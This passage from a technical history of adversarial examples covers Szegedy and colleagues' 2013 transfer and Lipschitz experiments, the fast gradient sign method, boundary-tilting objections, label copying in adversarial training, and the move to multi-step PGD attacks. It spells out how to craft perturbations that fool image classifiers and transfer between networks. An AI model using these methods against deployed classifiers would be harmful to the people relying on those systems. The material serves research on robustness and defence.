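Many of the resulting error rates overstate the effect of the alterations. The linear model with very strong weight decay misclassified 21% to 25% of the images altered for the networks with hidden layers, but it already misclassified 21% of the unaltered images. The two networks with two hidden layers are a better test, because they made no errors on these images before the alterations. The 100-unit network misclassified 20.3% of the images altered for the 200-unit network, and the 200-unit network misclassified 6.6% of those altered for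 the 100-unit network. The highest error rate on either network was 48%, for images altered to fool the linear model with very strong weight decay. Those images also had the largest distortion, at 0.14, which may partly explain the higher rate.

The second experiment was cleaner. They split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves and trained three networks. Networks A and B learned from the first half and had different layer sizes. Network C learned from the second half and had the same layer sizes as A. All three misclassified about 2% of the unaltered test images. Szegedy and colleagues then altered the test images to fool each network in turn. They also made a second version of each alteration, in the same direction but stretched to a distortion of 0.1. (They describe this as a 40% increase, but going from 0.06 to 0.1 is an increase of about two thirds.)

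| Altered to fool | Shown to | What the two networks share | Error at about 0.06 | Error at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | Training images | 26.2% | 98% |
| B | A | Training images | 6.25% | 96% |
| A | C | Layer sizes | 5.9% | 43% |
| C | A | Layer sizes | 8.2% | 27% |
| B | C | Neither | 5.1% | 22% |
| C | B | Neither | 8.2% | 50% |

With random noise of the same size, error rates were 2.2% to 2.6% at 0.06 and 2.6% to 2.8% at 0.1, hardly higher than with no noise. The 5.9% in the third row is therefore a real but small effect, and the 43% is a large one. Stretching probably helps so much because the original change stops just past the first network's boundary. If the second network's boundary is slightly further out, only the longer change crosses it.

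Networks trained on the same images shared almost all their mistakes at a distortion of 0.1, even though their layer sizes differed. Networks with the same layer sizes but different training images shared far fewer. The errors seem to depend more on the data than on the design, which fits the paper's claim that the structure of the blind spots "is connected to the data distribution in a non-obvious way".

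The experiment was limited because both halves came from the same collection of digits, so C had seen different images of the same kind. The networks were also small, and Szegedy and colleagues had no MNIST results yet for convolutional networks, the type normally used for photographs. Still, even partial transfer between separately trained networks is hard to explain if each network's errors are only an accident of its own training. Biggio and colleagues had used the same tendency to attack a classifier through a substitute. Szegedy and colleagues took it as evidence about learning and did not discuss how an attacker could use it.

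### How much can a network stretch a change?

They also tried to measure how unstable a network could be. A Lipschitz constant is the most that a function can stretch the distance between two inputs. If layer $k$ has constant $L_k$, then for every input $x$ and change $r$,

$$\|\phi_k(x) - \phi_k(x+r)\| \le L_k\,\|r\| .$$

A layer of weighted sums stretches distances by at most the largest singular value of its weight matrix, which is the factor by which the matrix lengthens the direction it lengthens most. The nonlinear step in AlexNet replaces negative numbers with zero, and this never moves two values further apart. Nor does max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small patch. Each layer can only stretch what the previous one passes on, so the constant for the whole network is at most the product of the layers' constants:

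$$L \le L_1 \times L_2 \times \dots \times L_K .$$

For AlexNet, Szegedy and colleagues calculated upper bounds of 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the five convolutional layers and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the three fully connected ones. They did not multiply these bounds together, but the product is 792,792, excluding the contrast-normalisation layers, which have their own bounds.

A bound of this kind can guarantee that no adversarial example exists within some distance of a picture. Suppose AlexNet gives the right label a lead of 10 points over every other label. The difference between two scores changes by at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the distance that the whole list of scores moves, so the label can't flip unless the picture changes by at least

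$$\frac{10}{\sqrt{2} \times 792{,}792} \approx 0.000009 .$$

When pixel values range from 0 to 1, the smallest change an ordinary image file can store is 1/255, or about 0.004, in one pixel value. This is more than 400 times the guaranteed distance, so the guarantee, though mathematically correct, covers no altered image that such a file could store.

The bound is this large partly because it multiplies the maximum stretch of every layer, even if no single change can be stretched that much by all of them. For example, if one layer doubles horizontal distances and leaves vertical ones alone, and the next triples vertical distances and leaves horizontal ones alone, their constants multiply to 6, but no change grows by more than a factor of 3. The product is exact only if each layer maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction the next layer stretches most.

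Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, credit Szegedy and colleagues with the first upper bound on a neural network's Lipschitz constant, and show how far such a product can exceed the true constant. They trained small networks with only two inputs so they could search the whole input space for the steepest point. For a network with ten layers, the product was 19,248, while the steepest slope the search found was 17.1. They also proved that computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for networks with two layers, and so impractical in general. For a version of AlexNet with different weights, their product was 36 million, and a refined method reduced it to about 5.5 million.

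Zou, Balan and Singh (2018), in *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that the product for the convolutional layers of another trained AlexNet was about 2,510. They also measured the largest possible stretch in the immediate neighbourhood of each of 500 real photographs, and the highest value was 1.44. They then moved 50 photographs in the direction that these layers stretched most, and changes of roughly 1% of a photograph's length were enough to change its label. So small changes can fool a network even where its convolutional layers stretch distances very little.

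This supports an objection Shalizi raised in 2014. He found the Lipschitz argument unpersuasive as an explanation because the constant describes the worst case anywhere in the input space, while adversarial examples occur next to particular pictures. Szegedy and colleagues had themselves warned that a large bound does not imply that adversarial examples exist, and that they had not tried to explain transfer in their analysis. They suggested penalizing each layer's bound during training but did not test this.

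Later researchers obtained more useful guarantees by calculating bounds around a given input. Avant and Morgansen (2021), in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks*, did this for AlexNet and the larger VGG-16, and reported the largest guaranteed distances known for networks of that size. Researchers still use the simple product as a first estimate, for example in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023).

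### Training on the mistakes

Szegedy and colleagues hoped that adversarial examples would make networks more accurate on ordinary images. They compared the idea to hard-negative mining, an established computer vision method in which developers look for training examples a model gets badly wrong and give them more weight in the next round of training. Adversarial examples would extend this method to mistakes on images outside the training set.

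Szegedy and colleagues trained an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 units each on a mix of the original images and adversarial examples. They kept a pool of adversarial examples and, during training, continually replaced a random part of it with new ones computed for the current network. This was an early form of what is now called adversarial training.

| Training method | Test error |
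|---|---|
| Weight decay alone | 1.6% |
| Carefully applied dropout | about 1.3% |
| Weight decay and adversarial examples | below 1.2% |

Dropout switches off random units during training so that the network does not rely too much on any one of them. MNIST has 10,000 test images, so the gain over weight decay is roughly 40 images and the gain over dropout roughly 10. A difference of 10 could easily be due to chance, and Szegedy and colleagues called the results preliminary.

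The error fell only when Szegedy and colleagues also computed adversarial examples for the outputs of the hidden layers and trained the layers above on them. Examples from the higher layers seemed much more useful than those made from the images. The experiment therefore suggests that training against worst-case changes inside a network can reduce ordinary errors, but it is weak evidence that training on altered images does.

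They reported only the error on unaltered images, so we don't know whether the new network was harder to fool. Shalizi suspected that the training might just move the adversarial examples somewhere else. Each new example also required a full L-BFGS search, and Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy later wrote that this much computation had made the method impractical.

### Pockets

It was unclear why a network that had learned enough about digits to classify more than 98% of new ones correctly would misclassify a nearly identical version of each of those digits. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples occupy "pockets" so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, but so widespread that one lies close to virtually every test image. They compared them to the rational numbers, which lie arbitrarily close to every point on a line even though a point chosen at random has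 zero probability of being rational.

The comparison is wrong if taken literally, because a finite Lipschitz constant guarantees a region without mistakes, however small, around every picture that the network classifies correctly by some margin. A looser version could still be true, and it would solve the puzzle, because a test score is an average over likely inputs. Members of Shalizi's reading group likewise pointed out that a classifier could be wrong at points arbitrarily close to every picture without any effect on its expected error. Shalizi added that it would be hard to prove such points exist.

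The group also discussed explanations that don't require pockets. David Choi suggested that the effect might be common to all classifiers with very many inputs, since most points in a high-dimensional space may lie close to some boundary. Shalizi suggested that even 10 million training images leave big gaps in a space with so many dimensions. Training rewards a network for classifying those images correctly and doesn't constrain how it behaves in the gaps, so the network may be doing exactly what its designers trained it to do.

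Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, later called it a myth that adversarial examples are hard to find and occur in small pockets. In *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, he says that networks misclassify most arbitrary points. One network that he and his colleagues tested labelled about 70% of random noise images as horses with high confidence. But those images were nothing like photographs, and the 2013 experiments had found hardly any errors in random directions close to real digits, so the noise result does not settle how common errors are near real pictures. By then, he and his colleagues had proposed a different explanation for adversarial examples, that networks behave too much like linear models.

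Szegedy and colleagues said they did not understand how often adversarial examples appear, and left the question to future research. The answer matters most to people who want to know where a classifier will fail in ordinary use. Goodfellow later answered that adversarial examples are very unlikely to occur naturally, but that they matter even without an attacker because training on them can improve accuracy on unaltered inputs.

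Researchers began to consider attackers after the 2013 paper, which describes no one who would want to fool a classifier. In the Scale AI interview, Alexandr Wang remarked to Szegedy that the paper had not been framed as a matter of safety. ICLR later named it runner-up for the conference's first Test of Time award and credited it with helping to start research on adversarial attacks and defences (ICLR, 2024).

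## 2014 to 2015: Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy explain the effect and train against it

After the 2013 paper, nobody knew why such small changes fooled networks, and finding each one took a slow search. In December 2014, three researchers at Google, Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy, addressed both problems in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They argued that deep networks are easy to fool because they behave too much like linear classifiers. If so, computing a single gradient is enough to make an adversarial example, which is fast enough to do throughout training.

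Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy wrote that adversarial examples expose "blind spots" in training algorithms. So they were using the term for a fault in how classifiers learn, while Szegedy and colleagues had earlier used it for places in the space of inputs.

### Small changes that add up

Take a linear classifier with two labels, and write its score as $\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{x} + b$, with weights $\mathbf{w}$, pixels $\mathbf{x}$ and bias $b$. The sign of the score decides the label. Adding a change $\boldsymbol{\eta}$ to the picture adds $\mathbf{w}^\top\boldsymbol{\eta}$ to the score. Suppose the attacker may move each pixel by at most $\epsilon$, which is a budget in the max norm. To raise the score as much as possible, he moves every pixel with a positive weight up by $\epsilon$ and every pixel with a negative weight down by $\epsilon$. Each pixel then adds $\epsilon$ times the size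 of its weight, whatever the weight's sign:

$$\boldsymbol{\eta} = \epsilon\,\text{sign}(\mathbf{w}), \qquad \mathbf{w}^\top\boldsymbol{\eta} = \epsilon \sum_{k} |w_k| = \epsilon\, m\, n$$

Here $n$ is the number of pixels and $m$ is the average size of a weight. (The paper leaves the $\epsilon$ out of the first formula but includes it in the result.)

An MNIST digit has 784 pixels. If every weight has size 0.1 and $\epsilon$ is 0.25, each pixel shifts the score by 0.025, and together they shift it by 19.6. With softmax, that total shift multiplies the odds of one label against the other by more than 300 million.

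Suppose the attacker instead flips a coin for each pixel to decide whether to move it up or down. The picture changes by as much in both the max norm and the L2 norm, but most of the contributions cancel. The shift averages zero, with a standard deviation of $0.025 \times \sqrt{784} = 0.7$. The aligned shift is 28 times that standard deviation. This ratio is the square root of the number of pixels, so it grows with the size of the picture. This explains why Szegedy and colleagues could add a lot of random noise to a digit without changing its label.

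Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy call the effect "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding a message inside something ordinary-looking. A linear classifier responds to whatever lines up with its weights, even if other signals in the picture are much stronger.

Deep networks are not linear, but their designers keep them nearly linear because that makes them easier to train. The most common nonlinear step, which AlexNet uses, is linear on either side of zero. Even in networks built from S-shaped functions, developers try to keep the values in the middle of the S, where the curve is almost straight. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy therefore expected that a change designed to fool a linear classifier would also fool a deep network.

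### The fast gradient sign method

A deep network has no single list of weights that connects the pixels to the score. Over a short distance, though, its loss $J$ is approximately linear in the pixels, and the input gradient takes the place of the weights:

$$J(\boldsymbol{\theta}, \mathbf{x}+\boldsymbol{\eta}, y) \approx J(\boldsymbol{\theta}, \mathbf{x}, y) + \boldsymbol{\eta}^\top \nabla_{\mathbf{x}} J(\boldsymbol{\theta}, \mathbf{x}, y)$$

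Here $\boldsymbol{\theta}$ stands for all the network's weights and $y$ for the right label. The same reasoning as before gives the change that raises the right-hand side the most:

$$\boldsymbol{\eta} = \epsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_{\mathbf{x}} J(\boldsymbol{\theta}, \mathbf{x}, y)\big)$$

In the *fast gradient sign method*, the attacker computes the gradient once, keeps only the sign of each slope, multiplies by $\epsilon$ and adds the result to the picture. A pixel with a slope of 0.18 and a pixel with a slope of 0.0001 both move up by $\epsilon$, because the max norm measures only the largest change to any pixel, and moving the second pixel as far as the first doesn't increase it. The L-BFGS search needed many gradients for each picture because it looked for the smallest change that worked. The new method takes a single step of the full size $\epsilon$ and doesn't check whether a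 smaller change would have been enough.

For a linear classifier with two labels, no change within the budget does more damage. One such classifier, trained to tell 3s from 7s, made 1.6% errors on unaltered digits and 99% after the change. For deep networks the method is an approximation, but it still worked on most images:

| Classifier | Images | $\epsilon$ | Error | Average confidence in the wrong label |
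|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, no hidden layers | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

A maxout network is a deep network in which each unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums. CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The confidence figures, which the 2013 paper lacked, show that the two deep networks' typical mistake was an unknown unknown, an error made with high confidence.

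An $\epsilon$ of 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white, so these changes are easy to see. The researchers defend the choice by arguing that almost every MNIST pixel is either ink or blank paper, and that people read the altered digits easily.

Their most famous example, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, is a much subtler change to a picture of a panda. GoogLeNet, a network trained on ImageNet photographs, labelled the original correctly with 57.7% confidence. After a change with an $\epsilon$ of 0.007, it labelled the picture a gibbon with 99.3% confidence, although the two pictures look identical. Goodfellow later explained that the change was too small to alter the 8-bit version of the picture used for publication. It existed only in the more precise numbers fed to the network, and saving the picture as an ordinary image file would have erased it. The example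 shows how sensitive the network is, but an attacker who can only upload image files couldn't have used that exact change.

### Confident labels for noise

If networks are too linear, they should also fail on inputs that are far from any real picture. A linear score keeps growing as the input moves away from the boundary, so the classifier becomes more confident as the input gets stranger. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy tested this with "rubbish class" inputs, which a person would not put in any category. They made 10,000 images of pure noise and counted an error whenever a classifier trained on digits gave any label a probability above 0.5.

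The maxout network made an error on 98.35% of them, with an average confidence of 92.8%. Softmax was partly responsible, because it has to divide all the probability among the ten digits. When the researchers replaced it with ten separate yes-or-no outputs, the error rate fell to 68%, but the average confidence was still 87.9%. A softmax classifier without hidden layers made errors on 59.8% of the examples, so the errors don't require a deep network.

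The errors were unevenly spread across the labels. The maxout network classified 45.3% of its false positives as 5s and none as 8s.

Other researchers had recently evolved "fooling images", meaningless pictures that a network confidently assigns to a chosen class, over tens of thousands of generations. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy found that one gradient step from random noise was often enough. On CIFAR-10, the network assigned the resulting image to the chosen class 75.3% of the time on average. The rate was lowest for airplanes, at 24.7%.

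One type of classifier behaved differently. A radial basis function (RBF) network compares the input with a stored template $\boldsymbol{\mu}$. In its simplest form, the probability it gives to a class is

$$p = \exp\!\big(-\beta\,\|\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu}\|^2\big),$$

which is high near the template and falls towards zero in every direction, at a rate set by $\beta$. The RBF network made no errors on the noise images. The fast gradient sign method did reduce its accuracy on digits, to an error rate of 55.4%, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unaltered digits. (Its outputs don't have to add up to 1, so its confidence can fall this low.) Its mistakes were thus known unknowns.

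RBF networks have not replaced ordinary ones because a template matches little beyond close copies of itself. The researchers tried to build deeper versions that generalise better, but every version nonlinear enough to resist the attack had a high error rate even on its training images. They concluded that making a network easy to train conflicts with making it resistant to attack.

They also trained a maxout network until it made no errors on noise. Changing a noise input by a single gradient step still fooled it, and its accuracy on real digits didn't improve.

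### Directions instead of pockets

The linear account implies that adversarial examples fill broad regions, because any large enough change that points even roughly along the gradient should fool the classifier. Szegedy and colleagues had suggested instead that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets scattered among the correctly classified images.

To see whether adversarial examples lie in small pockets, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy took an image of a 4 and moved it along the gradient-sign direction, varying $\epsilon$ from negative to positive values. The network's ten scores changed almost linearly with $\epsilon$. The right label scored highest only in a narrow range around the original image, and the wrong labels on either side stayed the same over wide ranges. If the adversarial examples lay in small pockets, the wrong labels would have appeared only briefly. The plot covers only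 one image and one direction, but Goodfellow published a similar one for a photograph of a car.

Broad regions also help explain transfer, since two networks with similar gradients will have overlapping regions of error. The researchers proposed that all the networks resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data. If so, two networks fooled by the same image should usually give it the same wrong label. Each digit has nine wrong labels, so two classifiers that chose among them at random would agree about 11% of the time.

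They altered digits to fool a deep maxout network and showed them to two shallow classifiers:

| Shallow classifier | Same label as maxout, all of maxout's mistakes | Same label, only where both were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 54.6% | 84.6% |
| RBF | 16.0% | 54.3% |

The last column is the fairer test, because the RBF network got many of the altered digits right. The high agreement between maxout and softmax is strong evidence against unrelated pockets, but weaker evidence that linearity is the reason. The RBF network is supposed to be the nonlinear exception, yet it agreed with maxout far more often than chance and with softmax 53.6% of the time. The researchers concluded that RBF networks must also behave linearly to a large extent. A simpler explanation is that a badly written 4 looks more like a 9 than a 0, so any two reasonable classifiers will tend to confuse it with the same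 digit. That would account for some of the agreement, though not obviously for the gap between softmax's 84.6% agreement with maxout and the RBF network's 54.3%. The paper claims only that linear behaviour explains a significant share of the common mistakes.

They also tested two other explanations. One was that adversarial examples come from the quirks of individual networks, so averaging many networks should remove them. An average of twelve maxout networks still misclassified 91.1% of digits altered to fool the average, and 87.9% of digits altered to fool just one of the twelve. The other explanation was that classifiers are fooled because they learn to tell digits apart without learning what real digits look like. A generative model that learned both misclassified 0.88% of unaltered digits and 97.5% of altered ones, though the researchers note that a different generative model might do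 better.

### The boundary-tilting objection

Tanay and Griffin, two computer scientists at University College London, raised the main objection to the linear account in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016). They accept that small changes add up over many pixels, but point out that the original score is also a sum over all the pixels. A shift of 19.6 flips the label if the right label leads by 5, but not if it leads by 500, and in a larger picture the lead may grow as fast as the shift.

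They trained one SVM to separate 3s from 7s at the usual 28 by 28 pixels and another on the same digits enlarged to 200 by 200. Both had an error rate of 2.7%. To make them misclassify 99% of the digits, an attacker needed changes with an L2 norm of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. This is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so having 51 times as many pixels did not make the classifier easier to fool. However, the researchers filled in the extra pixels from their neighbours, so the enlarged images contain little new information. The experiment shows that the number of pixels alone doesn't matter, but it doesn't rule out that a larger variety of faint patterns would make a classifier easier to fool.

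Their other example is more decisive, because the classifier is linear and has 10,000 inputs but no adversarial examples. The left half of every image is noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The classifier, an SVM, learns to ignore the left half and gives all 5,000 pixels on the right about the same weight. If that weight is 1, a white right half puts the score 2,500 above the boundary, and changing every pixel by 0.25 lowers it by only 1,250. To reach the boundary, an attacker has to turn the whole right half grey, and then a person couldn't tell which class the image belongs to either.

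Tanay and Griffin attribute adversarial examples to the angle of the classifier's boundary. Suppose a picture has two features. The first is −1 in one class and +1 in the other, and the second is always within 0.05 of zero. A classifier that uses only the first feature labels every picture correctly, and an attacker has to change a picture by 1 to reach its boundary. Another classifier adds ten times the second feature to the first. It also labels every picture correctly, since the second feature shifts the sum by at most 0.5, but lowering that feature by 0.1 brings a typical picture of the +1 class to the boundary. This boundary is tilted so that it lies almost parallel to the data. No test set of real pictures would reveal the problem, because they hardly vary in the second feature.

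They measured the tilt as the angle between a classifier's weights and the line joining the average images of the two classes. The second classifier in the example has a tilt of about 84 degrees. In their experiments, the tilt depended on regularisation, which means any restraint on how closely a classifier fits its training data. On the 3s and 7s, the most strongly regularised SVM had a tilt of about 4 degrees, and only large, visible changes could fool it. The least regularised had a tilt of about 83 degrees, and barely visible changes were enough. Test error was lowest at a level of regularisation between these two. They concluded that the strongest adversarial examples are a symptom of overfitting, which means fitting accidents in the training data that do not recur elsewhere.

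Some of their own results fit this conclusion poorly. When they rescaled the pixels before training, as developers often do, and chose the regularisation that gave the best accuracy, the tilt rose to about 86 degrees with one method and 90 with another. These two classifiers had test errors of only 1.2% and 1.5%, so a classifier can be strongly tilted and still perform well on new images. Overfitting also cannot easily explain transfer, as Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had already argued, because networks trained on separate halves of the data should overfit in different ways.

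The analysis is also limited to the linear case, as *The dimpled Manifold Model* notes. Tanay (2018) concedes in *Adversarial Examples, Explained* that the boundaries of modern networks are too convoluted for such a simple picture. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) extends the idea to deep networks by conjecturing that training on adversarial examples removes the tilt.

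The image halves refute the claim that linear behaviour in many dimensions is enough to produce adversarial examples. But the objection doesn't undermine the evidence that deep networks respond almost linearly over short distances. If they didn't, a single gradient step would fail far more often. The linear account explains how tiny changes add up, but not why networks give so much weight to directions in which real pictures hardly vary. Researchers proposed several other answers from 2018 onwards.

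### Training against the attack

A linear classifier has no good defence, because its score changes at the same rate everywhere. It can't stay constant around each training image and still give different images different labels. A network with a hidden layer can, if the layer is large enough, but ordinary training does not reward it for doing so. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy therefore changed the loss:

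$$\tilde{J}(\boldsymbol{\theta}, \mathbf{x}, y) = \alpha\, J(\boldsymbol{\theta}, \mathbf{x}, y) + (1-\alpha)\, J\big(\boldsymbol{\theta},\; \mathbf{x} + \epsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_{\mathbf{x}} J(\boldsymbol{\theta}, \mathbf{x}, y)),\; y\big)$$

The first term is the loss on the original image and the second is the loss on the altered one, with the same label. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy weighted the two equally by setting $\alpha$ to 0.5, a first guess that worked well enough. As in the 2013 experiment, the program updates the adversarial examples as the weights change, but it now makes new ones at every training step.

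The effect is easiest to follow with two labels, written +1 and −1. The worst change within the budget lowers the right label's lead by $\epsilon\sum_k|w_k|$, so the loss on the altered image is

$$\ln\!\Big(1 + \exp\big(\epsilon \textstyle\sum_k |w_k| - y(\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{x} + b)\big)\Big).$$

(The paper's version also multiplies the first term by $y$, which is correct only for the label +1.) In the earlier example, the attack reduces a digit's lead by 19.6 points. A digit with a lead of 10 is then misclassified by a margin of 9.6, and its loss is about 9.6. A digit with a lead of 30 keeps a lead of 10.4, and its loss is almost zero.

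This makes adversarial training gentler than L1 weight decay, which adds a penalty proportional to $\sum_k|w_k|$ even when the model classifies an example correctly by a wide margin. A maxout network learned well from adversarial examples with an $\epsilon$ of 0.25, but L1 weight decay on the first layer, with a coefficient of just 0.0025, left the error rate above 5% on the training set.

The researchers hoped that the new loss would also improve accuracy on ordinary digits:

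| Maxout network | Training | Error on unaltered test digits |
|---|---|---|
| 240 units per layer | Ordinary | 0.94% |
| 240 units per layer | Adversarial | 0.84% |
| 1,600 units per layer | Ordinary | 1.14% |
| 1,600 units per layer | Adversarial | 0.782% |

They enlarged the network because the smaller one still misclassified some of the altered training images. They also changed the stopping rule, so that training ended when the error on altered held-out images no longer fell. The last figure is an average of five runs, four with an error of 0.77% and one with 0.83%.

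The smaller network's improvement amounts to about 10 test images and may be chance. The larger network's improvement of about 36 images is less likely to be chance, although the new stopping rule may account for some of it. The result was the best anyone had reported for methods that ignore how the pixels are arranged, but the previous best of 0.79% was statistically just as good. Goodfellow's claim that adversarial examples matter even without an attacker is based on these results, which cover only handwritten digits.

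Resistance to adversarial examples improved much more. The error rate on images altered with the fast gradient sign method fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. The new network misclassified 19.6% of images altered to fool the original, while the original misclassified 40.9% of images altered to fool the new one. Training made errors on altered images rarer, but the new network's average confidence in the errors it still made was 81.4%. The test used the same one-step attack as the training, and stronger attacks later defeated networks trained this way.

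Training on random noise did not work as a substitute for adversarial training. The researchers trained one network on images with $\epsilon$ randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel, and another on images with each pixel changed by a random amount of up to $\epsilon$. The fast gradient sign method still produced error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%, with average confidence above 97% for both networks. This may be because random changes mostly cancel out. In the linear example, they typically shifted the output by 0.7, while adversarial changes shifted it by 19.6.

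Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy found that altering the input usually worked better than altering the outputs of hidden layers, which had produced the gains in the 2013 paper. In the newer networks, those outputs had no upper limit, so training made them so large that a change of $\epsilon$ no longer mattered. The two papers used different kinds of network, which may explain the different results.

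### Copying the label

In active learning, a program picks the unlabelled inputs that would be most useful for training, and a person labels them. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy remark that adversarial training can be seen as active learning. Adversarial training uses the gradient to create a new image that the network is likely to get wrong, then copies the label from the nearby original instead of asking a person. One pass through MNIST produces 60,000 newly labelled images without further human labelling, but the method depends on the copied labels being right.

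The procedure could contradict itself. If two training images from different classes are less than $2\epsilon$ apart, some image lies within $\epsilon$ of both and could receive either label. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked four collections of images for this, using the max norm:

| Images | Usual $\epsilon$ | Smallest distance between training images of different classes |
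|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

The last two figures leave out a few duplicates and very noisy images. In every collection, the distance is more than twice the usual budget, and on MNIST it is also more than twice the 0.25 that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy used. Copying each image's label to its perturbed versions therefore creates no contradictions for these images. But Yang and colleagues measured only the images in the collections, which are fairly clean, and they acknowledge that other pictures of dogs may look more like cats.

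Consistent labels can also be wrong. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tried to change which digit people see in an image while staying within the budget. Their program took a test digit, looked for the closest training digit of another class after small shifts and rotations, and moved the image towards it. They counted a change as successful if more than 70% of the people labelling the result agreed on a new digit. With an $\epsilon$ of 0.3, the program succeeded for 21% of the digits, and changes made by hand succeeded for 26%. With an $\epsilon$ of 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%.

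Twice a budget of 0.3 is still less than 0.737, so those copied labels would have been consistent but wrong. The worst-affected network had a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of test digits, no change of up to 0.4 would alter its label. It agreed with people on only 12% of the digits changed by hand, because it kept the original label, as guaranteed, even after the digit had turned into another one.

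Tramèr and colleagues aimed their changes at people, whereas the fast gradient sign method targets a network. Its changes to digits mostly look like a meaningless pattern over a legible number, so copying the original label is much safer there. It may become less safe as the defence improves. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, cite a finding that images made to fool a robust network are more likely to fool people too. They attacked their own most robust network on CIFAR-10 with the usual $\epsilon$ of 8/255, or 0.031. From a small study with human volunteers, they estimated that the original label no longer fitted about 10% of the altered images, even though the classes in CIFAR-10 are almost seven times $\epsilon$ apart. The network got 26% of the altered images wrong by the original labels, so more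 than a third of those errors may not have been errors.

Changing an image can also make its label less certain without making it wrong. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, give the example of images that clearly belong to one class but, once changed, have a 10% chance of belonging to another. Copying the old label onto all of them has the same effect as getting 10% of the labels wrong. They proved that, under certain conditions, such errors must occur and that, for small budgets, the guaranteed minimum rate of label errors grows with $\epsilon$. They also altered a set of CIFAR-10 training images once, copied the labels and trained a network on them in the ordinary way. With large enough changes, the network began to overfit, as networks do when some labels are wrong. Random noise did not have this effect, even at 80/255.

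Copying the original picture's label to the altered one is safe if the label is correct and a careful person would be as sure of it after the change as before. These conditions usually hold when the picture is clear and the perturbation budget is small. The method can't label a picture that isn't a slightly altered version of a labelled one. For the white dog in Lakkaraju and colleagues' example, the most similar training pictures may well be white cats, and copying their label would repeat the classifier's mistake.

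## 2016 to 2026: attack and defence become a measured contest

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had tested their adversarially trained network with the same attack they used to train it, a single gradient step, but an attacker who has the weights can take more than one. In 2016 Goodfellow, Alexey Kurakin and Samy Bengio were already attacking networks with several smaller steps, and it became clear that a defence could do well against one attack and fail against another that took a few more steps. Over the next few years researchers settled on rules for the contest: a stated norm and budget, an attacker who knows the whole defence, and eventually a standard set of attacks.

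### Why one step was not enough

The fast gradient sign method assumes that the loss rises in a straight line from the original picture to the edge of the budget. Training can make that assumption false without making the network safer. Suppose the loss along the attack's direction is 0.1 at the original picture, 4 halfway to the edge and 0.1 again at the edge. The one-step attack jumps to the edge, where the network gives the right label. An attacker who takes small steps stops halfway, where the right label has a probability of less than 2%. Training on one-step examples lowers the loss only at the edge, so the peak can remain.

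Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, found that networks trained on adversarial examples made in one step with a large perturbation budget had no resistance to multi-step attacks. A single step produces such a narrow range of examples that a network can learn to recognise them. With a small budget, the loss is often close to linear, so one step ends up near where many steps would, and the training works reasonably well.

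Researchers now call the failure catastrophic overfitting. It is easy to miss, because accuracy on unaltered images stays high. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) gives results for CIFAR-10 networks trained on one-step examples and then tested with AutoAttack, a much stronger set of attacks:

| Budget in training and testing (max norm) | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
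|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 90.81% | 74.72% |
| 12/255 | 80.23% | 0.00% |

Researchers keep trying to repair one-step training because it takes relatively little computation. Adding random noise before the step kept 30.17% accuracy at 12/255 in the same experiment. But a repair may only move the collapse to a larger perturbation budget. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), the accuracy of a fast method called FreeAT under AutoAttack fell from 28.04% at 12/255 to zero at 16/255. Training with ten steps still gave 22.29% at 16/255.

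### Training against the worst change

Mądry and colleagues wrote the contest as a single problem:

$$\min_{\boldsymbol{\theta}}\; \mathbb{E}_{(\mathbf{x},y)}\Big[\max_{\|\boldsymbol{\delta}\|_\infty \le \epsilon} J(\boldsymbol{\theta},\, \mathbf{x}+\boldsymbol{\delta},\, y)\Big]$$

In the inner problem, the attacker takes a picture $\mathbf{x}$ with label $y$ and looks for the change $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ within the budget that raises the loss $J$ the most. In the outer problem, the defender chooses the weights $\boldsymbol{\theta}$ that make this worst loss as small as possible on average. Statisticians had studied problems of this form since Abraham Wald's work in the 1930s and 1940s. The earlier adversarial training also fits the formula, with one gradient step as a rough solution to the inner problem.

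For a better answer, Mądry and colleagues used *projected gradient descent* (PGD), which repeats

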